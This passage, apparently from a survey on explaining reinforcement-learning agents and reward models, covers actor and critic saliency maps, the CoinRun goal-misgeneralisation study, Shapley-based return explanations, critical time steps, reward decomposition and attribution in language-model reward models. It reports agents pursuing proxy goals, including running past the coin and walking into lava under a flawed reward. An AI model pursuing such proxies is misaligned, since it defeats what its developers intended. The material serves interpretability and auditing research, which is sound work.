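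The same reasoning applies to any hazard that an agent handles well. If a robot reliably brakes for pedestrians and loses little by doing so, a pedestrian barely changes its expected return. The value map may then leave the pedestrian blank because the robot is safe, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the robot overlooks pedestrians.

Garcin and colleagues also looked for this split in trained agents. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. Compared with the shared network's internal features, the separate actor's features carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken and 20% less about which training level it was playing. The separate critic's features carried 48% less information about the action and 35% more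 about the level. This makes sense, because the reward still available depends on the particular level, while the right response to an obstacle often doesn't.

The separation isn't complete. Information about the state value rose in both networks, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that this was mostly because the critic influences which situations the agent visits during training. The critic therefore helps explain how a policy was learned, even if the finished policy never uses it.

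A network may not use all the information in its features, so these figures don't show what a map of each output would look like. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) compares maps of two outputs, the policy and the probability of winning, for one network and a single chess position. Black can force checkmate in two moves. A rook gives check, the white king steps aside, and the rook mates with a bishop defending it. The gradient map for the best move's logit gave positive scores to the rook and the bishop and a negative score to the white king. The map for the winning probability also gave a high score to White's queen, which a black knight could capture. That capture is a good reason to expect Black to win, but it plays no part in the mating sequence. Poupart cautions that such maps have limited predictive power, and this comparison covers only one position.

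Greydanus and colleagues compared the two kinds of map over whole episodes of Atari games and found that the regions most important to the actor were generally "very different" from those most important to the critic. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the actor's map highlighted a new target while the agent was lining up its shot. The critic's map still highlighted an alien the agent had just hit, so anyone using it to find out what the agent was aiming at would have picked the wrong alien. The critic's map highlighted the new target only once the agent had fired and a reward was imminent.

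The critic's map was more revealing in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. The actor's map mostly showed the ball and the paddle, which the agent needs to return the ball. The critic's map was nearly inactive at first. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for 70 frames while the agent dug its tunnel there. An auditor with only the actor's map could easily have missed this strategy. But these observations come from researchers watching videos of a few agents, so they don't show how often the maps differ.

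If an agent chooses actions by their estimated value, features that matter to the estimate can affect its behaviour more directly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers some evidence of this, also from Breakout. The bricks received about 60% of the attribution in agents trained with two Q-learning methods, but only about 20% in agents trained with PPO and another actor-critic method. Changing the colour of the bricks sometimes made the Q-learning agents fail almost completely, but hardly affected the others.

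The remaining bricks determine how many points are left to win, so a value estimate could plausibly depend heavily on them. But the researchers think the store of old experience that Q-learning agents train on is also partly responsible. They also computed the actor-critic attributions through a layer that the actor and critic share, so their comparison of algorithms can't show how the actor's and critic's outputs differ within one agent.

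### What value maps showed in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of value attributions. It examines a PPO agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and pits to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is in effect the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it takes.

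They used integrated gradients to divide this estimate among the units of a hidden layer, then grouped the units into a few features that mostly corresponded to objects. Coins usually received positive credit, meaning "good news", while saws and enemies usually received negative credit, meaning "bad news".

The value maps were useful for explaining errors in the forecast, including two that did not affect what the agent did. In one, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a saw. Hilton and colleagues thought the errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

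They also tested whether features found through the value estimate mattered to the policy. They edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer read a chosen feature, and ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
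| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Value attributions had therefore led the researchers to features that the actor used. This is probably the best evidence that they can help to explain behaviour, but it depends on the design of the network. The actor and critic shared every layer except the last, so any feature that the critic used was also available to the actor. Only the edits could show that the actor used it. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent failed 32% of levels because of them, far more than the blinded agent did. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws, which the maps had not shown.

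Some credits had an unexpected sign, such as positive credit for part of a saw. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens because certain objects tend to appear together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same forecasts on every training level, and would differ only if someone moved the coin away from the wall.

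### The agent that ran through the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere within reach. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had studied does the same, although its value maps showed the coin raising its value estimate. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

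They then compared the critic's average output over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps of the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps were less conclusive than the averages because they did not rule out some influence from the coin.

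Up to this point, the actor's behavior and the critic's estimates seemed consistent. Neither depended on the coin, which suggested that the agent's goal was the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the agent were trying to reach the states its critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

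The critic had learned to use the wall as a proxy for the coin, though the wall was reliable only in training. The actor had learned a different proxy, moving right. Langosco and colleagues describe this as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Nothing in training pushed the two proxies to match. The level ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent could never go past the wall, and running right earned exactly the same reward as running to the wall.

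An auditor would have made different predictions depending on which evidence was available:

| Evidence | Apparent goal | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value map on ordinary levels, with the coin as good news | Reach the coin | The agent will go to the coin if it is elsewhere | It generally ran past |
| Value estimates with the coin moved | Reach the wall | The agent will stop at a permeable wall | It ran through |
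| The agent's movements with the coin moved | Move right | The agent will run through a permeable wall | It ran through |

Both predictions based on value attributions failed, but the attributions may still have been right about the critic. A value attribution explains the critic's forecast of reward, and on the training levels a nearby wall was a very good sign that reward was coming.

The correct prediction in the last row comes from watching the agent, and attributing the actor's output might not have made it as obvious. An agent that runs right in almost any situation probably also does so at the reference input, so a complete attribution method would give no feature much credit. The map would be nearly empty and would not show that the agent moves right. It could still help the auditor, because if neither the coin nor the wall gets credit for the action, moving the coin or opening the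 wall is unlikely to change what the agent does.

The CoinRun result shows that an actor's behaviour can diverge from its critic's value estimates even when the two share most of a network, but not how often this happens. The agents in these studies are small networks that play games or control simple simulations, and nearly all the direct comparisons involve PPO or closely related algorithms. Later work on goal misgeneralisation has focused more on preventing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) made it less common by training agents on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible return, but it also used small grid worlds.

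### What a critic can reveal about training

The critic learns directly from the reward, so it is useful for finding out what training rewarded and what returns the agent's situation usually leads to. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used it this way in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for every change in its health. Naderi et al. changed one part of the game state at a time and recorded how the critic's output responded, rather than computing attributions.

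The critic had learned a good deal about the game. An agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the tested states the critic gave the highest value to the version with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe. It gave a higher value to a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than to an unripe one 99.3% of the time. The critic also used the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. In 89.1% of the tested pairs, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the value in both early and late scenes, since a full inventory usually means the agent has already completed most achievements.

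Despite this knowledge of the rules, the agent collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes and ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava. The critic's output may help explain why. In 72% of the states just before the agent entered the lava, the predicted value was negative, so ending the episode immediately, for a return of zero, looked better than continuing.

The reward scheme explains how that can happen. Once the agent has completed the achievements within its reach, only changes in health still affect its reward, and an agent at full health has to lose a point before it can regain one. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018. Starvation also reduces health before it kills the agent, while lava ends the episode with no penalty.

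The negative values suggest that this is why the agent walked into the lava, but they don't prove it. A critic predicts the return under the agent's own policy, and if the policy were certain to enter the lava on the next step, the correct prediction would be zero. The values might also be negative in many late-game states where the agent keeps playing. Naderi and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the reward. When they added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

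Maps of the actor can also help reveal flaws in the reward. When Greydanus and colleagues mapped the policy of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent, they noticed that it wasn't tracking the ghosts it was supposed to avoid, so they checked the reward and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

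## What changes when the explained quantity is the reward the agent goes on to receive?

A critic predicts the return without acting, so explaining its output can't show what the agent would have earned without seeing a particular feature. To explain the return itself, an auditor has to hide the feature from the agent, let the agent act on what remains, and measure the reward it collects. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) worked out how to do this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Earlier studies had applied Shapley values to an agent's policy or value estimate, but neither approach shows how much a feature contributes to performance. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues extended the framework, called SVERL, to explain behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately.

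### Hiding a feature from the agent or from the forecast

Each target has its own Shapley game. In all three games the players are the features of the current state s, and a group C of players stands for the features that remain visible. Only the payoff differs:

- In the behaviour game, it is the probability that the agent takes a given action when it sees only the features in C.
- In the outcome game, it is the expected return from s when the agent sees only C in s and sees everything in all other states.
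- In the prediction game, it is the forecast of the return by someone who sees only C. The agent still sees everything and acts as usual.

There is no reference input. The credits add up to the difference between the payoff with every feature visible and the payoff with none.

A trained policy expects a complete observation, so the auditor has to decide what the agent would do with part of it missing. SVERL looks at all the states that match the visible features and averages the agent's action probabilities over them, weighted by how often the agent visits each one:

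π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

Here s_C is the visible features, and the sum is over states s′. This policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the features in C. The prediction game averages the value estimate in the same way.

The outcome game has a simple link to the advantage. If the agent never returns to s within an episode, its payoff is Σ π_C(a | s) Q(s, a), where Q is the true action value and the sum runs over actions. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's credit for the return is

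Σ_a Q(s, a) × (the feature's credit for the probability of a)

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so a feature's credits for them add up to 0. Subtracting the state value from every Q therefore doesn't change the feature's credit for the return, and the advantage can replace Q in the formula. A feature gets a lot of credit for the return if it steers the agent away from a disastrous action, but none if it only shifts probability between equally good actions.

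The delivery robot at its crossing shows how this differs from a value attribution. Suppose its action values are the true returns and a hidden feature takes its reference value of 0. If the robot can't see the pedestrian, it goes and collects 6 instead of the 7 it gets by waiting. If it can't see its cargo, it still waits and collects 7. The return credit is therefore +1 for the pedestrian and 0 for the cargo, while the state value gave −2 and +5. The pedestrian's two credits have opposite signs because its presence makes the robot's situation worse, but seeing it helps the robot choose the better action.

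### An arrow and a distance

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three targets with a car that drives through a city using road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but turning left also leads to the destination by an equally long route. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and shows 2 miles. Turning right there would take the car off the map and end the episode. The car loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for reaching the destination, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

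Suppose the car follows the arrow, ignores the distance, and picks a direction at random if it can't see the arrow. At the first junction, hiding the arrow lowers the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5, so the arrow's credit for the turn is 0.5. Its credit for the return is zero because both turns earn 8. At the second junction, a car that can't see the arrow earns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4, so the arrow's credit for the return is 9 − 4 = 5.

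Someone predicting the reward without seeing either feature knows only that the car passes both junctions equally often, and forecasts 8.5. Either the arrow or the distance alone identifies the junction, so at the first junction the two features share the change from 8.5 to 8 equally.

| Explained quantity | First junction: arrow | First junction: distance | Second junction: arrow | Second junction: distance |
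|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction the arrow decides where the car goes, has no effect on what it earns, and lowers the forecast.

The top two rows are based on a car that guesses when it can't see the arrow, while the last is based on a forecaster who infers what is hidden from what is visible. SVERL's standard rule lets the policy infer too. On this route, 10 miles always comes with a right arrow, so under that rule a car that sees only the distance turns as if it had seen the arrow. Although the car never uses the distance, the distance and the arrow then get equal credit, 0.25 each for the turn at both junctions and 2.5 each for the return at the second.

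An auditor who wants to know whether the car reads the distance could instead draw the hidden features from their usual values, independently of the visible ones. For this car, that gives the same credits for the turn and the return as the table. But the policy may then face combinations that never occur, such as a left arrow at 10 miles, and a neural network's output for an impossible input may mean little. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own rule for this reason, though they accept that the choice may depend on the user. The choice could matter a great deal in a safety audit, because a car that reads the distance and a car that ignores it would behave differently if someone put up a wrong sign.

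### Games in which the targets disagree

Noughts and crosses is the clearest example of how explaining a predicted return can miss what matters. Beechey and colleagues study an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the return from every state is zero. In one position the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Those two squares get the most credit for the return the agent goes on to receive, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose. Explaining the predicted return instead gives every square zero credit, because the prediction is a draw whatever the board looks like.

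Value maps can miss a pedestrian when a robot reliably brakes. Return credit does not have this problem because it measures what would happen if the robot failed to see the pedestrian.

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the credit assigned to a single clue can change sign depending on which output is explained. The simplest version has four possible codes, AA, AB, BA and BB. The agent has three guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. After it guesses AA, a clue shows that one letter is in the right place, so the code is either AB or BA, and the agent tries BA. The clue gets large positive credit for both the guess of BA and the return, but large negative credit for the predicted return.

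With the clue, the agent has an even chance of being right on its next guess, so its expected return is −0.5. If only this clue is hidden, the agent can't tell its situation from the one where no letter was right and the code must be BB. That situation comes up half as often, so under SVERL's rule the agent guesses BB a third of the time, which wastes a guess and lowers its expected return to −0.83. Hiding the clue raises the forecast, however, from −0.5 to −0.33, because the code might be BB, in which case the next guess would be certain to succeed. The clue therefore helps the agent choose its guess, but it also lowers the forecast by ruling out the case where the agent would already know the code.

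Return credit can be negative even for information that a good agent needs. In a simulated taxi game, the 2023 study found that the destination received negative credit while the passenger was still waiting for a pick-up. This credit comes from groups of features that leave out the passenger's location. A taxi that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to drive to the destination too early. Hiding the destination from a taxi that sees everything else would not raise its return, because the agent already plays optimally with the full view.

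Credits for one target can help test an interpretation of the credits for another. In a small game of Minesweeper, some unopened squares that contained mines had negative credit for the return. A plausible reason was that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues checked this by computing each square's credit for the probability of opening that square. The credits were positive, which is consistent with this explanation.

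The disagreement between targets doesn't depend on these games being small and chosen to be easy to follow, or on the unusual features some of them have, such as a return that is always zero. The 2023 study also found a persistent difference between credits for the return and credits for the value estimate in a randomly built grid world with 80 states.

### What credit for the return leaves out

Credit for the return reflects only what the reward measures. Suppose the left-hand route from the first junction passes a school and the right-hand route doesn't. Both routes still earn 8, so the arrow still gets no credit for the return, although it alone decides whether the car drives past the school. An auditor who counted drives past the school would find that seeing the arrow lowers the expected number from 0.5 to 0, for a credit of −0.5. The outcome game works with any measurable consequence,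 so once someone has thought of a possible harm, an auditor can replace the agent's reward with a direct measure of it.

The result also holds only for the environment where the auditor measures it. On CoinRun's training levels, running right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so an auditor measuring returns there could not have told the two behaviors apart.

Hiding a feature in a single state may have little effect on the return, even when the feature matters. A pedestrian usually stays in a robot's view for many frames, so a robot that misses them in one frame will probably see them in the next and brake slightly later. The return credit in each frame could then be close to zero, even if missing the pedestrian in all of them would cause a collision. To address this, the 2023 study defines a global version that hides the feature in every state and averages the credits over the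 states the agent visits. In a small grid world, it gave 1.43 to the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 to the vertical one. Averaging the ordinary credits for behaviour or prediction doesn't give a useful summary, because under SVERL's rule each feature's average over the states the agent visits is exactly zero.

Measuring a return also requires more than access to the network. The auditor needs a good simulator, enough recorded experience, or the ability to run the agent with features hidden, which would be too dangerous with a real car among pedestrians. Learned action values could replace the true ones in the formula above, but the critic's errors would then carry over into the credits.

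### Approximating the credits

Exact SVERL credits are impractical for most real agents, partly because the payoff for each subset of features involves an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate them. For the return, their method, FastSVERL, uses three networks in sequence:

1. One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from observations with some features masked. It can't recover what is hidden, so the training pushes it towards the average over matching states, which is π_C.
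2. Another learns the return that follows when the agent acts on a masked observation in one chosen state and normally everywhere else. A single network covers all combinations of states and masks.
3. The last one learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once.

They checked the results on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact computation. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, though errors in one network made the next less accurate. That threshold corresponds to a typical miss of 0.1, which would matter in a game where hiding the decisive clue changes the return by 0.33.

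For behaviour explanations, Beechey and Şimşek found that they could drop the first network and use one randomly drawn matching state each time. This halved the training time and matched the accuracy of a network trained on exact payoffs. They also updated explanations of the value estimate while an agent was still learning. The error jumped when the policy changed quickly if they made only one or two explanation updates per policy update, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50, so an auditor could in principle follow an agent through its training.

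The largest games used to test FastSVERL had up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, and training took about as many updates as in somewhat smaller versions. But these runs covered only behaviour explanations, and there were no exact answers to compare them with. It is therefore still unclear whether FastSVERL can explain returns accurately at that scale. It is also unclear whether its explanations help people, since the paper leaves user studies to future work.

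### Which moments decided the result?

An auditor investigating a failure may want to know when things went wrong before asking which feature was responsible. To find out, the auditor can divide the final reward among the time steps of an episode instead of among the features of one state.

*EDGE*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, explains an episode's final reward by predicting it from a recording of the episode. The method needs only the states, actions and rewards, not access to the policy or the critic. A recurrent network processes the steps in order, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs, captures similarities between steps and between episodes. A linear layer then predicts the final reward, and its weights serve as importance scores for the steps.

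To test the scores, Guo and colleagues forced agents to take random actions at the 30 steps that their method most often ranked as important. This lowered a Pong agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when four other methods chose the steps. The advantage nearly disappeared in a simulated contest between a runner and a blocker, where the win rate fell by 35 points with their method and 29 to 34 points with the others. Most of those differences could have been due to chance.

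A step can predict the result without causing it. In one lost game of Pong, the method highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake probably came earlier, and an auditor who looked at just the highlighted steps would see only its consequences.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene on the agent's actions instead. They train a second agent, the mask, which decides at every step whether to replace the original agent's action with a random one. The mask learns to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the expected total reward the same, so the steps it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, the agent can move almost anywhere while the ball travels towards its opponent, but a random move as the ball reaches its own paddle will probably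 lose the point.

This tests the effect of actions directly. Cheng and colleagues report that their method identifies critical steps more accurately than EDGE and methods based on the value function. They also argue that the model behind EDGE performs poorly on long episodes. However, training a mask takes a lot of interaction with the environment. *RICE* (2024) reports similar accuracy with much more efficient training, and uses the critical steps to improve agents whose learning has stalled.

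Comparing the agent's action with a random one may not give a safety auditor the contrast they need. If 1 of 50 possible actions would cause a crash and the rest are harmless, a random choice picks the dangerous one only 2% of the time, so the mask could mark the step as unimportant. The auditor would find the step's importance only by comparing the agent's action with the dangerous one. Steps are also critical only for the reward, so a step that decides whether the car passes the school would not count as critical.

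Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in a study with 30 people, showing half of them important time steps and the other half the feature maps of Greydanus and colleagues. Asked to tell a well-trained agent from one that had adapted too closely to a single opponent, 11 of 15 people succeeded with time steps and 10 of 15 with feature maps, which is not a clear difference. All 30 then saw both kinds of explanation for the same episodes, and 21 found the time steps more helpful for understanding why an agent had won or lost. If people had no preference, a majority that large would occur about 2% of the time. However, these answers show only which explanation people preferred, not whether they understood the failure correctly.

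The two kinds of explanation work well in sequence. Explaining the reward by time step narrows an episode down to a few moments, and explaining the action can then show what the agent responded to at each of them.

### What kind of reward, and from which events?

A return can also be divided by its ingredients. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies when the reward is a sum of parts, such as progress, delay and damage. The agent learns a separate action value for each part, and the parts add up to the usual action value. In the delivery robot's case, they might look like this when it has cargo and a pedestrian is in front of it:

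| Part of the reward | Waiting | Going | Waiting minus going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Delay | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Collisions | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | +1 |

The robot waits because the expected penalty for a collision outweighs the penalty for the delay. Feature attribution identifies the pedestrian as the reason but doesn't show which consequence the pedestrian affects. A robot that waited only because running into people slows it down would get the same feature attributions, but its reward decomposition would show a delay penalty instead of a collision penalty.

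The two divisions can be combined. Suppose that without the pedestrian, waiting has a delay penalty of 1 and going has none. The pedestrian's credit of +2 for "waiting minus going" then consists of +3 from collisions and −1 from delay. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a related idea to Ms. Pac-Man, using three maps for different parts of the reward. One highlights ghosts, another energy pills and the third dots. In one example, the agent moves down into a ghost and earns a reward on the next frame. The maps link the move to the ghost, though one example can't show that the agent moved for that reason.

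Developers usually have to build the decomposition into the agent during training, and they choose its parts, so a harm without its own reward component does not appear in the table. The numbers are also the agent's learned estimates of future reward, and the actual rewards may differ.

Instead of asking what kind of reward a value consists of, Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, ask which future events it comes from. They train a "belief map" alongside the action values. For each state and action, the map holds the expected number of future visits to every other state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever training updates an action value, it updates the map in the same way. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results then gives exactly the agent's action value:

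Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; s′, a′) R(s′, a′)

where H is the map, R is the reward, and the sum runs over all future states s′ and actions a′. The guarantee requires a table of values in which both Q and H start at zero. It does not hold for neural networks, although the authors found that the maps were still informative there.

In blackjack, the player draws cards to get close to 21 and loses by going over. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. When the player's cards totalled 7 and the dealer showed a 5, the poorly trained agent's map put more weight than the well-trained agent's on eventually going over 21 after taking another card. This explained why the poorly trained agent tended to stop too early. Simulating its games would have shown that it stopped early, but not the mistaken expectation that led it to stop.

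An auditor generally can't recover that expectation from the action values after training. Yau and colleagues show this with a start state where two actions lead to different places, and the agent can earn at most 2 from either one. Both actions have a value of 2, so the auditor can't tell from the value which future it stands for. The auditor can still run the finished agent and watch where it goes, but can't reconstruct which expected events the training had built into the value.

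Temporal policy decomposition splits the same forecast by time, giving one expected outcome for each future step up to a chosen horizon. This helps because discounting can hide when a reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 9 on the next step and a reward of 10 on the step after it both have a value of 9. The action value is the same whichever reward the agent is heading for, but the step-by-step forecast shows which one it is.

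## Should an audit of a reward model explain a score, a comparison or the trained policy?

In the games of the last section, programmers wrote the reward into the environment. Nobody can write such a rule for answers to open-ended questions, so developers of language models usually use a reward model. An auditor can explain one of the reward model's scores, the margin between two scores, or the behaviour of the policy trained on the scores. These explanations can differ, partly because the usual method of training a reward model determines the margins but not the scores themselves.

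### What the comparisons leave open

The standard reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a margin into a probability of preference. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for a labelled pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. The loss falls as the margin in favour of y_w grows.

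The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so any amount the prompt adds to both scores cancels out. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences.

Equivalent functions also lead to the same policy. Developers usually want the policy to score highly without drifting far from the model they started with, so they maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The best possible policy is then

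π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the score leaves this policy unchanged, for the same reason that adding the same amount to every logit leaves an agent's probabilities unchanged. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the extra term more directly. It scores several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average from each score.

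Two reward models could therefore fit the preference data equally well and produce the same policy, yet assign different credit to the same word in the prompt. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt, but this is only a convention, and nobody can tell from the comparisons whether it is the right one.

Since f(x) doesn't depend on the response, it can't change the credit that gradients, integrated gradients or Shapley values give to any word in the response. An auditor who keeps the prompt fixed and replaces only the response with a neutral one is already explaining the margin between the two responses. The prompt can still receive credit for a margin if it changes how the model compares the responses. For example, the instruction "answer in one sentence" may turn length into a disadvantage.

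### A score of 9 and a margin of 2

Suppose that a user asks how to dispose of old batteries, and a reward model scores two responses. Both are polite, but response A is longer. In this invented example, the score is a simple sum:

| Part of the score | Response A | Response B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Politeness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Length | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 2 |

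An auditor who explains A's score of 9 would report that two thirds of it comes from the prompt and only a small part from length. But length accounts for the entire margin between the two responses, and the margin decides which one the policy learns to favour. If the developers retrained the model and every response to this prompt scored 6 points less, the scores would be 3 and 1. The predicted preference would still be 88%, but length would now make up two thirds of A's score.

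Politeness explains none of this margin because both responses are polite. If A were compared with a rude response of the same length, the margin would be 1 and politeness would explain all of it. The auditor has to choose which response to compare with A, just as an auditor of a policy has to choose a contrast action. Other responses the policy often gives to the same prompt are a natural choice, since training compares the policy's own responses with one another.

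Absolute scores do matter when someone compares them with a fixed threshold, for example to filter out bad responses. The prompt's 6 points could then decide whether a response passes. In a related result, *KTO* (2024) proves that two reward functions that imply the same preferences and the same best policy can still assign different distributions of value to the same responses when the point of comparison stays fixed.

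The margin between two responses' scores is not always well defined either. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the preferences, the best-fitting reward model depends on how often each response appeared in the training comparisons. An explanation of its margins then partly reflects how the developers sampled the data.

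### Splitting a score inside the reward model

The example above assumed that the score was a sum of parts with clear meanings. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that comes close to this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features from a very long list. In their larger model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any response. The score is

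r(x, y) = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its learned weight. They used GPT-4o to describe the features from the texts that activate them.

This sum explains an absolute score. For example, one feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. It raises the score of a correct solution to a maths problem, but a wrong solution to the same problem probably activates it too. To explain why one response scores higher than another, the auditor can multiply each weight by the difference in the feature's activity between the two responses. Features that are equally active in both responses then cancel.

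Finding a feature inside a reward model doesn't show how much the score depends on it. *SteerRM* (2026) identified features in one reward model that respond to formatting such as lists, headings and code blocks. It then used them to reduce formatting bias in five other reward models from the same family of language models. The features carried over to all five, but how much they contributed to the score varied by model.

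Ordinary reward models allow a similar split by layer. The last step in such a model multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights, called the reward head, and adds up the results. Each internal number is the sum of what every layer has added to it, so the score is a sum of layer contributions. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, computed this split for two public reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs each. Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's information separately. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf reports.

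Nadaf then checked whether the parts with the largest contributions also had the largest effects. He ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one part's output with that part's output for the rejected response, and measured how much the score changed. If the split identified the causes of the score, the two rankings of the 64 parts should have been similar. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork-Reward pair, the three largest contributions came from the MLPs in the last three layers, but the largest effect by far came from the MLP in the first layer.

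These averages come from only three of the 695 preference pairs for each model, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125. That is enough to show that an auditor can't assume a large contribution means a large effect, but not how often the two differ. Swapping all 64 parts took about 30 minutes per pair, so a larger test would be slow.

Nadaf attributes the disagreement mainly to redundancy, meaning that parallel parts can compensate when a late part changes. This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the reward head come after it. A simpler possibility is that this MLP adds almost the same amount to both responses' scores. It would then contribute a lot to each score but almost nothing to the margin, and swapping its output would change very little. The large effects of the early layers also need some caution, because replacing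 an early part's output gives the later layers a mixture of two texts. Nadaf acknowledges that such swaps can put a model into states that no real input would produce.

### Which expert decided the comparison?

Some reward models combine several scoring functions, called experts. A router uses the prompt to give each expert a weight, and the final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. The weights are easy to read, so earlier researchers described each expert by the prompts on which it had the highest weight. But the weights don't depend on the response, so they can't explain on their own why one response scored higher than another.

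Suppose that expert A has a weight of 0.8 and gives both responses a score of 5, while expert B has a weight of 0.2 and gives them scores of 6 and 1. Expert A has four times the weight but contributes nothing to the margin between the responses. Expert B contributes the entire margin, 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) calls this product of the weight and the score difference the contribution contrast.

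They trained a reward model with 20 experts on preferences from Reddit and ranked the response pairs for each expert in three ways. The table shows averages for the highest-ranked pairs, in per cent.

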